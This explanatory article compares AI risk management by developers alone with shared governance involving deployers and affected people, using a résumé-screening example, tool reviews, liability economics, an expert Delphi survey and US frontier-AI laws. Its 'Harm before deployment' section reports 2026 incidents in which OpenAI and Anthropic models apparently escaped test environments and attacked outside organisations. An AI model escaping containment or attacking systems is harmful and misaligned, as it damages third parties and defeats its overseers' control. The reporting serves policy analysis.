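# Shared governance of AI risk by developers, deployers and affected people, compared with risk management by developers alone

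## Who builds, deploys and is affected by an AI system

AI risk governance determines who looks for the harms an AI system might cause, who reduces them, and who decides how much risk is tolerable. Most current guidance addresses the organisations that build AI models, but a model usually passes through other organisations before it affects anyone. People disagree about how much of the work these other organisations should do. Some would leave it all to the builders. Others would have each organisation manage whatever it controls, and a third group would also give a say to the people the system is used on.

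In a hypothetical example, a company trains a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can then do tasks such as drafting letters, summarising documents and writing code. A software firm pays for access to the model and builds a tool on it that scores résumés from 0 to 100 against a job advertisement. An employer buys the tool, leaves the cut-off at the recommended 70, and advertises for an accounts clerk. One applicant, who has done this kind of work for six years, scores 64. The employer sends her a standard rejection without anyone there reading her résumé.

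The model company and the software firm are both developers, meaning organisations that create an AI model or system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5 and ChatGPT. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components into a usable product. The model company made a general-purpose model, which others can build into many different products, and the software firm made a system. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers.

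The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The applicant, who may never learn that there was a system, is one of the affected people, on whom it has effects whether or not they use it. *Appendix A* to the voluntary AI risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise says that affected people "do not necessarily interact with the deployed system".

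The value chain is the series of organisations through which the model passes. "Upstream" means nearer the model's maker and "downstream" nearer its use. Real chains are longer than this one. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, also count suppliers of data and computing power, hosting services, and firms that adapt models for particular fields. They point out that in earlier chains, a developer building a system for one task often worked alongside the customer, and both could foresee most of what might go wrong. The maker of a general-purpose model, by contrast, may not know that anyone is using it to screen accounts clerks.

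The terms for these roles vary across the literature. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for something close to a developer. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the software firm the deployer and the employer the user. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines a deployer as anyone who puts AI into products or services, whether for internal use or for customers. In that survey's terms, the software firm would be both a specialised developer and a deployer.

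Some organisations are both developer and deployer, such as a company that trains a model and runs its own public chatbot on it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, counts a platform as the deployer when its own AI answers in public. It also counts a developer as the deployer when harm comes from the developer's own handling of what users gave it, for instance through a leak. Someone who asks the chatbot for help with a private letter is a user, not a deployer, but can also be an affected person if the advice is bad.

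### What each party knows, can change and stands to lose

| Party | Knows | Can change | Stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company (developer) | The training data, its own test results, the failures it has found | The model, and the terms on which others may use it | One customer among many, and some reputation |
| Software firm (developer) | How the tool turns a résumé into a score | The choice of model, the instructions to it, the scoring method | Its contracts, possibly the business |
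| Employer (deployer) | The job, the pool of applicants, what follows from a score | The cut-off, whether a person checks the results, whether to use the tool at all | Good candidates, and money if someone sues |
| Applicant (affected person) | Her own work history, and that the employer turned her down | The wording of her résumé | The job and its income |

Nobody in the table can see the whole chain. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why risks stay hidden from the organisation at the end of it. Firms upstream may keep what they know confidential for commercial reasons. They may also be unaware that they have created a risk. Finally, some risks arise only when parts are combined. Suppose the model tends to give low marks to text with missing headings, and the software firm's file converter sometimes strips headings out. Neither fault would cause a problem alone, but together they could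 get an applicant rejected for having a résumé with an unusual layout. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) observes that organisations developing a system, in turn, often lack information about how others may use it.

There is fairly good evidence that changing the language model that screens job applications can shift the odds for whole groups of applicants, even when the employer changes nothing. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of fourteen models in the role of a recruiter's screener, with over 24,000 paired job postings per model. Such audits compare how matched applications fare when they differ in a signal of race or gender. An earlier bias towards White applicants had gone from the models of 2024 and later, which each showed either no significant gap or a gap of 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points,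 while the newer models favoured women or showed no gap. The audit tested models in an experimental set-up, not commercial products, and gaps of this size would be invisible in any single rejection.

The last column of the table shows the greatest imbalance, because the applicant has the least power over the outcome and, relative to her means, probably the most at stake. Economists would call her loss an external cost because it falls on someone outside the deal between the firms. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, since companies may have too little reason to pay for reducing harms to third parties. They also warn that when many products rest on one model, a fault in the model can spread to all of them. If other employers in town screen with tools built on the same model, the same fault may lead them all to reject the applicant.

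### The four parts of risk management

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Bengio and colleagues divide risk management, which is done repeatedly, into four parts: identifying risks, evaluating them, mitigating them and governing the whole process.

Identifying a risk means finding and describing something that could go wrong. Developers commonly use published lists of risk types and threat modelling, a structured way to trace how a harm might come about. They can also ask experts and affected people. In the hiring example, somebody has to realise that the tool might mark down career gaps, which many people have because they were caring for a child or a parent. Evaluation then involves estimating the size of the risk and comparing it with a standard. The software firm could run the same résumé through the tool with and without a two-year gap and measure the difference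 in score. Other methods include benchmarks, which are standard tests, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. None of these methods reliably predicts how a system behaves once people are using it, so the firm's own testing cannot replace the employer's record of actual rejections.

Mitigation is anything that reduces the risk. The software firm could remove dates from résumés before the model processes them. The employer could have a person read every résumé that scores between 55 and 70, which would have included the applicant's 64. The model company could restrict who gets access or forbid certain uses in its terms. Governance connects this work to the organisation's aims and makes particular people responsible for it. It determines who signs off on a release, who hears about incidents and who has the authority to switch the tool off. A firm with weak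 governance can have excellent test results that nobody acts on. When the model company issues a new version, the software firm has to start looking for risks again.

Some risk will remain after treatment, and the standard term for it is residual risk. Suppose the software firm finds that, at a cut-off of 70, the tool wrongly rejects 2 in every 100 qualified applicants, and that further improvement would cost more than the firm wants to spend. By selling the tool anyway, the firm accepts this residual risk. If 10,000 qualified people apply through the tool in a year, about 200 of them will be wrongly rejected.

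NIST advises against trying to eliminate risk entirely, since no organisation can prevent every failure and the attempt wastes resources. The difficulty is that an organisation can accept a risk on other people's behalf. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness "to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", but also notes that residual risk directly affects end users or other people and communities. When the firm accepts the risk, the 200 applicants miss out. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of February 2026 there was no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

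Under developer-only risk management, the developer does all four parts of the work and also decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. One alternative is to split the tasks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) proposes that developers and deployers each take the tasks for which they have, or could get, enough information, capability or opportunity to act. Under that rule, the software firm would test the scoring and the employer would watch the pattern of rejections. The applicant also has information, since she knows she can do the job, but the rule assigns tasks only to developers and deployers.

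### Consultation, duty, right and vote

In multistakeholder governance, several kinds of party, including affected people, hold defined tasks, rights or votes. The term predates its use for AI. In the 2005 Tunis Agenda, published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, governments called for a "multi-stakeholder approach" to managing the internet.

In the general academic sense, a body can be multistakeholder without including the people affected by its decisions. *Multistakeholderism* (Raymond and DeNardis, 2015) defines the term as two or more classes of actor addressing a problem they regard as public, under procedural rules that spread authority among them. Its four classes are states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society, which includes campaign groups and private individuals. Four of the eleven possible combinations of two or more classes leave out civil society,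 so a body of governments and software firms could qualify without including any job applicants. The paper also found that the way authority works varies widely among bodies called multistakeholder, so it is hard to tell from the label alone who can make decisions.

The weakest position a party can hold is to be consulted, which means that others ask for its view but are free to disregard it. NIST places potentially affected people roughly here, as a separate audience that informs the framework's primary audience. The Internet Governance Forum is similar in this respect, because its founding text, the Tunis Agenda, makes it non-binding and gives it no oversight function. If the software firm invites a panel of job-seekers to comment, and they object to the scoring of career gaps, the firm can still sell the tool unchanged.

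A duty is a task that a party must perform and must answer for neglecting. The employer, for example, might have a duty to check its rejections for bias. Assigning a duty can also shift a burden onto someone weaker. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to settings in which software providers have shifted risk management onto end users, and warns that this can undermine risk management when the people responsible lack practical control. Requiring applicants to make sure that a machine can parse their résumés would be such a shift.

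A right lets its holder demand something that another party has a duty to supply. The applicant might have a right to an explanation of her score of 64, or to a new review of her résumé by a person. Both are forms of redress, which covers any way for a harmed person to obtain an explanation, a review, a reversal or compensation. Redress addresses individual cases after the harm has occurred, so it may get her an interview but doesn't change the cut-off of 70 for the next applicant.

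A vote gives its holder a share in a decision, while a veto lets its holder block the decision alone. If job-seekers held two of nine seats on a board that set the cut-off, the other seven members could outvote them every time. With a veto, they could stop the tool from going into use until the firm dealt with career gaps. *The Last Vote* (2025) proposes matching the form of participation to the level of risk, with public comment and hearings where risk is low, citizen panels and workshops where it is moderate, and binding joint decisions, including veto rights and access to appeals, where it is high. An applicant who wins an appeal changes only her own result, whereas a representative's veto changes the result for every applicant, most of whom will have had no part in choosing that representative.

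## Why most risk-management work is written for developers

An employer that wanted job applicants to help set its cut-off score would find very few published methods for involving them, while a software firm that wanted to test its scoring for bias would find far more. Hardly anyone objects in principle to involving applicants, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists end users and impacted communities among those who can have a role in managing risk.

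### Tools and lists of measures

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference by reviewing 226 tools for responsible AI. These are things an organisation can apply directly, such as checklists, questionnaires or code, rather than statements of principles. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, searched Google Scholar and Scopus for phrases such as "AI risk management" and "responsible AI auditing". They took the top 100 results for each phrase, which left 1,313 papers after they removed duplicates, and added the tools in five earlier reviews. Discarding work on other subjects left 416 papers. They then applied stricter criteria, keeping only the 226 tools that gave concrete steps and made clear which role or stage of work they addressed. Two of the researchers separately coded a sample, and their agreement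 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for roles and 0.88 for stages.

In the paper, a tool counts as validated if its own documentation reports some check that it was usable or effective. This is a low standard, since a hypothetical case study was enough, but only 82 tools met it. The paper reports 151 unvalidated tools, for a total of 233, but its percentages fit 144 unvalidated tools, so 151 is probably an error. The shares below are of the 82 validated tools, and the counts are calculated from those shares. One tool can address several roles.

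| Role in the review | Who this might be in the hiring example | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Engineers at the model company or the software firm | 64 | 78.0% |
| Designers | The software firm's product managers | 44 | 53.7% |
| Leaders | Executives at any of the three companies | 15 | 18.3% |
| End users | The employer's recruiter, who works with the scores | 9 | 11.0% |
| Impacted communities | The applicant, or a group that speaks for her | 8 | 9.8% |

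These roles are jobs rather than organisations, which makes the review's findings about deployers harder to interpret. Its "end users" are people who use a system's output for an organisation's purposes, so most would work for a deployer. Its "deployers" are the testers, auditors and integrators who fit a finished model into existing systems, and they might equally work for the software firm. The abstract lists deployers among the neglected roles, but the findings describe many tools that serve developers and deployers together. The review is therefore good evidence that affected people and front-line staff lack tools, but weaker evidence about employers, hospitals and public offices as organisations.

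Kuehnert and colleagues found few tools for affected people, and most of those are for use after a system is running. One is a browser extension that shows users who might have targeted them with political advertisements. Only one validated tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, involves affected people in considering whether a system is worth building. The count excludes unpublished tools that companies use internally, and the researchers accept that it may overrepresent well-funded areas of research.

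Lists of recommended measures have a similar gap. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 widely discussed documents and sorted them into 23 types. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 measures and monitoring after deployment for 50. User rights and recourse, which includes explanations and remedies, accounted for 19, or about 2%, and eight of the documents had none. They chose the documents by hand, however, and note that these mostly concern frontier AI and pay less attention to purchasers, users and affected communities, so a different selection might have given a different share.

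*AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a new method of risk assessment, instead groups deployers with providers. It argues that most of the literature takes an "internal" viewpoint, that of providers and deployers controlling their own processes, and overlooks the people outside. By this account, the literature includes the viewpoint of an employer that uses a hiring system but leaves out the job applicant's.

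### Research papers

Companies' published research also concentrates on work that only a developer can do. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model check to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A model then assigned each paper to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

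Company papers increasingly fell into two of the eight categories, alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and testing and evaluation. Most of this work takes place before release, when the model has no deployer yet, so its natural readers are other developers. Work on ethics and bias, the category closest to the hiring example, came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation and false statements by models. They found these in 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. The category that covered hiring, advertising and marketing contained about 5 company papers and 16 university papers in more than five years, with credit for joint work divided. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, so the true numbers are probably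 higher, but they would have to be many times higher for these topics to make up a large share of the research.

### Laws and other governance documents

The pattern is different in law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have used a language model to classify AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reported "nearly identical levels of attention" to developers and deployers. According to the Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages*, the documents mention risks most often when covering deployment, operation and monitoring, and less often when covering data collection. By contrast, 50.0% of the validated tools in the Carnegie Mellon review address data collection and only 23.2% address deployment.

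This is real counter-evidence, but the method behind it is rough. In the pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (October 2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify over 950 documents. CSET explains that they chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April 2026 that covers more than 1,000 documents. The archive consists mostly of US government documents, the majority of them federal. In 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still working on a systematic validation of the classifications.

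The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage wherever governance language is present. This error could hide a moderate difference between the two parties if the model scores both generously. The April update also seems to have softened the finding. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a second-hand summary by the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, says that compliance duties fall "broadly" on developers and deployers. It also says that only 44% of the binding documents were in force, while 43% were defunct and 12% were proposals.

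Even an accurate attention score would not measure how much each party has to do. A law could name developers and deployers equally often but require developers to test, document and report, and deployers only to put up a notice. In the pilot, public administration was among the sectors with the most coverage, so some of the attention to deployers may come from rules for government agencies that use AI, which would not bind a private employer. The map records who proposes a rule, who must comply, who enforces it and who monitors it, so it leaves out anyone who only gains a right from the rule, such as the applicant.

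*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same MIT researchers, gives a quite different account of the law. It describes binding regulation as a patchwork that focuses on companies developing the most powerful and general-purpose systems. The two accounts are compatible if a short provision about one agency's software counts the same in the map as a major law on frontier developers. Still, the claim that risk-management work is written for developers holds better for tools and laboratory research than for law as a whole.

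### What large companies acknowledge

*Unmitigated?* examines which of 24 AI risks companies acknowledge in public. It covers 539 documents from the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model proposed the classifications and people reviewed them. Among the largest 100, the 13 developers of general-purpose models acknowledged 8.1 risks on average. Suppliers of AI infrastructure, such as chips and cloud computing, averaged 4.7, developers of specialised systems 3.8, and deployers 3.0.

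These groups overlap heavily, since 96 of the 100 companies are deployers, some of which also develop AI. If all 13 general-purpose developers are among the 96, the other 83 deployers acknowledged only about 2.2 risks on average. But part of the gap probably reflects companies' industry rather than their role. Even without the seven information-sector companies that the authors counted as general-purpose developers, that sector acknowledged 4.8 risks on average, more than any other sector.

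Companies further down the ranking acknowledge fewer risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that, among the largest 1,000 companies, deployers acknowledge 1.2 risks on average and 62% of all companies acknowledge none. Companies mention discrimination most often, but only 41 of the 96 deployers in the top 100 mention it.

What a company writes about a risk may not match what it does about it. Of the largest 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risk but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three reported a measure without naming a specific risk. The survey also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies. It does show that outsiders can learn less about AI risk from large deployers than from the large developers in the sample. It can't show whether deployers say little because nobody has written guidance for them or because they see little to gain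 from disclosure.

### Possible reasons for the focus on developers

Companies have great influence on AI research, although they do not write most of it. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI and companies produced 1,527, but the company papers had about 50% more citations. Authorship seems to affect the choice of subject. Universities wrote most of the research on ethics and bias, and governments wrote most of the documents in which deployers get equal attention.

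Authorship cannot be the main reason for the lack of research on use, though. If it were, universities should have studied high-stakes uses much more than companies did, but the figures were close, at 6% for universities and 4% for companies. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) also reports that developers and researchers leave out some of the same risks, notably those from human interaction.

Who pays for the research is harder to assess, because Strauss and colleagues counted authors' employers and not their grants, so the influence of funding on research papers remains conjecture. Some evidence suggests that commercial priorities affect whom developers consult. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that, in practice, developers involve outside parties mainly because of priorities such as customer value and compliance. The software firm's customer is the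 employer, so a firm with those priorities would ask the employer what it wants from the tool and might never speak to an applicant.

Access to models gives developers another advantage. Outside researchers often work through restricted interfaces, and some partnerships require the company's approval before publication. This well-established difference in access helps explain why companies lead on alignment. It is a much weaker explanation for universities' neglect of deployment, because researchers who can't see inside a model should, if anything, be more likely to study how people use it.

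The best-supported explanation is probably that some things are much easier to measure than others. Tool-makers favour the stages that offer a dataset and a score, and Kuehnert and colleagues attribute the large number of tools for data and modelling partly to the technical nature of those tasks. A focus on work done before release would not explain the pattern alone, because the earliest stage would then have plenty of tools too. That stage is the decision whether a system is worth having, and only 17.1% of validated tools address it, the lowest share of any stage, compared with 59.8% for statistical modelling.

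In the hiring example, the software firm can reuse its test for career gaps for every customer, but no comparable test can settle whether the employer should screen by machine at all. The employer's use of the software is also hard to measure because people react differently to the same output. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research on a child-abuse hotline in which senior call workers were more likely to let referrals through, a pattern that testing the software alone could not have revealed. This explanation is inferred from where the tools are concentrated, since the reviewers did not ask the tools' makers why they built them.

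Strauss and colleagues partly blame concern about catastrophic risk for the focus on developers. They argue that researchers who worry about human extinction treat the model itself as the source of danger, because of what it might do autonomously. If a model could be dangerous before any employer or hospital has bought it, its developer is the obvious party to instruct. Strauss and colleagues support this by tracing alignment and evaluation research to earlier writing on existential risk, which shows a shared origin but doesn't measure how much that origin contributed to the focus on developers.

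The two MIT datasets partly fit the idea. The 13 documents on mitigation focus on frontier AI and cover little on users' rights, while the AGORA documents cover little on risks specific to frontier AI and treat developers and deployers much alike. But the two sets also differ in other ways, including how the researchers chose the documents.

Concern about catastrophic risk is a poor explanation for why the tools in the Carnegie Mellon review are mostly for developers, because many of them deal with fairness or with explaining a model's output. Catastrophic risk also doesn't dominate what the large listed developers write in public. Of the 13 developers covered in *Unmitigated?*, 11 acknowledged discrimination and 2 acknowledged misalignment, the risk of AI acting against human goals. This second point is weaker because the 13 don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose documents might look different.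 Concern about catastrophe probably explains some of the focus on developers in writing about frontier AI and little of it elsewhere.

Independent researchers have little data on AI systems in use. They rely on databases of reported incidents, old or heavily aggregated chat records, and their own tests of public models. Companies have detailed logs but also a reason to keep them private, since the logs may contain evidence of bias or privacy leaks that could be used in a lawsuit. Companies and universities both publish little on high-stakes uses, possibly because universities lack the data and companies lack the motive. Strauss and colleagues document the difference in access and argue for the difference in motive, but nobody can tell from their count of papers what either group would have published under other conditions.

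They also overstate what AI companies can see. They credit the companies with "complete visibility" into the behaviour and use of their deployed models, yet they note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, covers people who use the company's app but not businesses that build on its models. The model company in the hiring example might have a record of the résumés that passed through its system, but it would not know whom the employer interviewed. Research on the tool's effects would therefore need the employer's records as well as the model company's.

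Kuehnert and colleagues suspect another reason is that people tend to see developers and designers as the main actors in AI. A more practical obstacle may be that nobody employs affected people to manage risk. An engineer can try out a bias toolkit during a paid working day, while the applicant would have to do the work unpaid while looking for another job. Earlier research cited in the review found that even end users need a financial incentive to take part in audits.

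## The case for placing the duties on developers

Many specialists in AI risk think developers should carry the duties, and they could be right even if tool-makers and researchers focus on developers partly because developers' work is easier to measure. Their argument starts with developers' control over the model. In the hiring example, only the model company can retrain the model. An employer that doubts the scores can check them by hand or stop using the tool, but that leaves the fault in place for every other employer.

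A developer can also correct many products at once. When they all run on one model through the developer's servers, a fault in the model can affect all of them, but the developer can fix it centrally, and its customers may not have to do anything.

Frontier developers are also easier to supervise than deployers because there are so few of them. A regulator with 50 inspectors could assign five full-time to each of ten frontier developers. If each visit took one inspector one day, the same 50 inspectors, working 220 days a year, would need about 91 years to visit a million deployers. This argument is much weaker for software firms that build products on other companies' models, because there are so many of them.

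Supporters also point to other dangerous industries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public is the group most vulnerable to aviation failures and the side effects of medicines, while engineers, manufacturers and regulators carry the main responsibility for preventing them. The comparison is a good reason not to burden affected people, but it gives little support for excusing deployers, because airlines and hospitals have heavy safety duties of their own.

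### The least-cost-avoider rule

The economics of liability makes this argument more exact. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should, as far as justice allows, minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. On that principle, the duty should go to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

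If bargaining were free, it would matter less whom the law required to act, because the people who stood to lose could pay whoever could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Rejected applicants can't realistically do this, because they don't know each other and most don't know which model scored them. The law's choice of who must act therefore largely determines whether anyone does.

For each party that could act, the rule requires a sum:

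total cost = cost of the precaution + harm that remains

The duty goes to the party with the lowest total, as long as that total is less than the harm that would occur if nobody acted.

Suppose 2,000 employers screen applicants with tools built on the same model, which marks down people with career gaps. At each employer, five qualified people a year miss out on a job as a result, losing an average of $3,000 each. The yearly harm is 2,000 × 5 × $3,000, or $30 million. The model's developer could remove 90% of it by retraining and testing the model, at a cost of $400,000 a year. The employers could achieve the same reduction if each paid a recruiter $6,000 a year to reread the résumés with gaps, at a total cost of $12 million a year.

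Suppose instead that the model treats career gaps fairly, but the recommended cut-off of 70 is too high for the jobs that 200 of the employers advertise. Each of these employers wrongly rejects 20 qualified people a year, again at $3,000 each, so the harm is $12 million. An employer can find and correct the problem by reading a sample of its rejections, which costs $2,000. No employer knows in advance whether it is among the 200, so all 2,000 have to check, at a total cost of $4 million. The model company would first have to learn about each employer's jobs and applicants, which would cost $10,000 per employer, or $20 million in total. Either precaution again removes 90% of the harm.

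| Who acts | Total cost if the model marks down career gaps | Total cost if the cut-off doesn't suit the job |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $30.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Model company | $0.4m + $3.0m = $3.4 million | $20.0m + $1.2m = $21.2 million |
| Employers | $12.0m + $3.0m = $15.0 million | $4.0m + $1.2m = $5.2 million |

In the first case, correcting the fault upstream costs the model company $400,000 however many employers there are, while correcting it downstream costs each employer $6,000, so the upstream correction is cheaper once there are at least 67 employers. In the second case, the model company's cost grows with every employer, because it has to buy information that the employer already has. Leaving the fault alone would be cheaper than making the model company responsible for it.

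The figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. To deal with this problem, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972) that courts leave the calculation to the party best placed to do it and act on the result, by making that party liable. For faults in the model itself, that party is usually the developer, which has the test results and can change the model.

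For very large harms, the threat of paying compensation afterwards is a weak incentive even for the right party. For example, if a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $200 million a year. It would therefore refuse a precaution that cost $300 million a year, even one that removed the danger entirely. This is a reason to impose duties on developers before anything goes wrong, as well as liability afterwards.

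### Harm before deployment

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) harmed outside organisations while their developers were still testing them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models. OpenAI was testing the capabilities of two models at the time, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026). Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

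In both incidents, the developers were using their own models, so there was no customer to set a cut-off or check a result. The four organisations they harmed had no part in the tests. A rule that applies only once somebody buys or deploys a system would have come too late to protect them.

OpenAI gave its own explanation on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It discusses misaligned behaviour in training and testing and the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations, all of which were under the company's control. It links to OpenAI's technical report and to one on the investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the openness but wanted more reason to trust the people in charge.

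The official response has been slower. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the request as the first test of the EU's enforcement powers. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. In early December it was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

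It is unclear whether the EU can punish anyone for these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In the United States, the FBI declined to comment in the days after OpenAI's disclosure, while others called for more transparency (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Both developers have explained themselves in public, but as of 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either.

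The incidents are strong evidence that the law must place duties on developers during a model's development, before its release. They have little bearing on who should check a hiring tool once employers are using it.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The largest survey on who should manage AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. It is a Delphi study, in which researchers ask a panel the same questions several times and show the members each other's anonymous answers between rounds. In September 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries gave their first ratings, with optional written reasons. In October and again in November, the researchers showed them the spread of ratings and the reasons, and the experts could revise their answers. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts.

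The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. Experts rated only those they knew about, so the number of respondents ranged from 34 to 163 per risk. They rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing the risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The definition of responsibility had three components:

- **Obligation:** how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk.
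- **Capability:** how far it has the skills and resources to do so.
- **Causal influence:** how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

The experts also rated each actor's vulnerability, meaning how exposed it was to the risk and how badly it would suffer. The paper charts the median ratings for every risk and summarises many of them in the text, sometimes without giving the figures.

| Actor | Median responsibility | Median vulnerability |
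|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developers | 4–5 for nearly all risks | Typically 3–4 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 for most risks | No overall range |
| Specialised developers | No overall range | Typically 3–4 |
| Deployers | "Moderate to high" (3–4) for many risks | No overall range |
| Infrastructure providers | "Moderate to high" for many risks, but also "comparatively low" | 2 for most risks |
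| Users | "At most 'moderate'" in the results, "moderate to high" in the discussion | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Affected people | 2–3 for most risks | 4–5 for nearly all risks |

The ratings support a leading role for general-purpose developers. One expert compared them to social media platforms, and thought it better to intervene with the platforms than with the individuals who share false information. According to the paper, deployers or users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms.

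But the results don't support leaving the work to developers alone. The experts gave governments and regulators the same high ratings, and a regulator that sets and enforces rules takes some decisions away from the developer. The experts also gave deployers a substantial share. Agreement was weakest in the middle of the scale, where the paper's verbal summary places deployers, so the study provides weaker evidence about deployers than about developers or affected people.

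Some experts rejected the main finding for particular risks. One argued that users should carry more responsibility for discrimination than developers of general-purpose AI, because a developer can't remove every harmful use of a general tool while keeping it useful. This expert compared the developer to a knife-maker, who could prevent knife crime only by selling blunt knives.

The broad definition of responsibility also makes the ratings hard to use with Calabresi's rule. The experts gave one rating for all three components, so an expert might give a developer 5 because it can prevent the harm cheaply, because it caused the harm, or because it ought to act whatever the cost. The experts also weren't asked which measures would work or what they would cost, so the ratings can't show which party is the least-cost avoider.

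Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the 188 authors work there. According to the paper, the bank did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. A bank mainly deploys AI, so it stands to gain if responsibility falls on developers. There is no sign that this interest affected the ratings, but the makeup of the panel may have. Only nine of the 227 experts who gave their type of employer worked for frontier AI companies, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

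### Voluntary frameworks and state laws

Frontier developers first made voluntary commitments, in documents called safety frameworks. In these, a developer names the capabilities it would consider dangerous, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. In some frameworks, the developer also commits to delaying release until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

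Companies can change their own safety commitments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that self-regulation may fail, citing a 2026 *Time* report that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. It also cites Coggins and colleagues (2025), who concluded that OpenAI's 2025 framework did not guarantee any particular measure against risk.

Three US states have since turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must:

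- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, by default every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury
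- give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

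New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened registration for the companies the act covers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the trade publication The Paypers.

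Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect on the same day, but it also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law with such a requirement.

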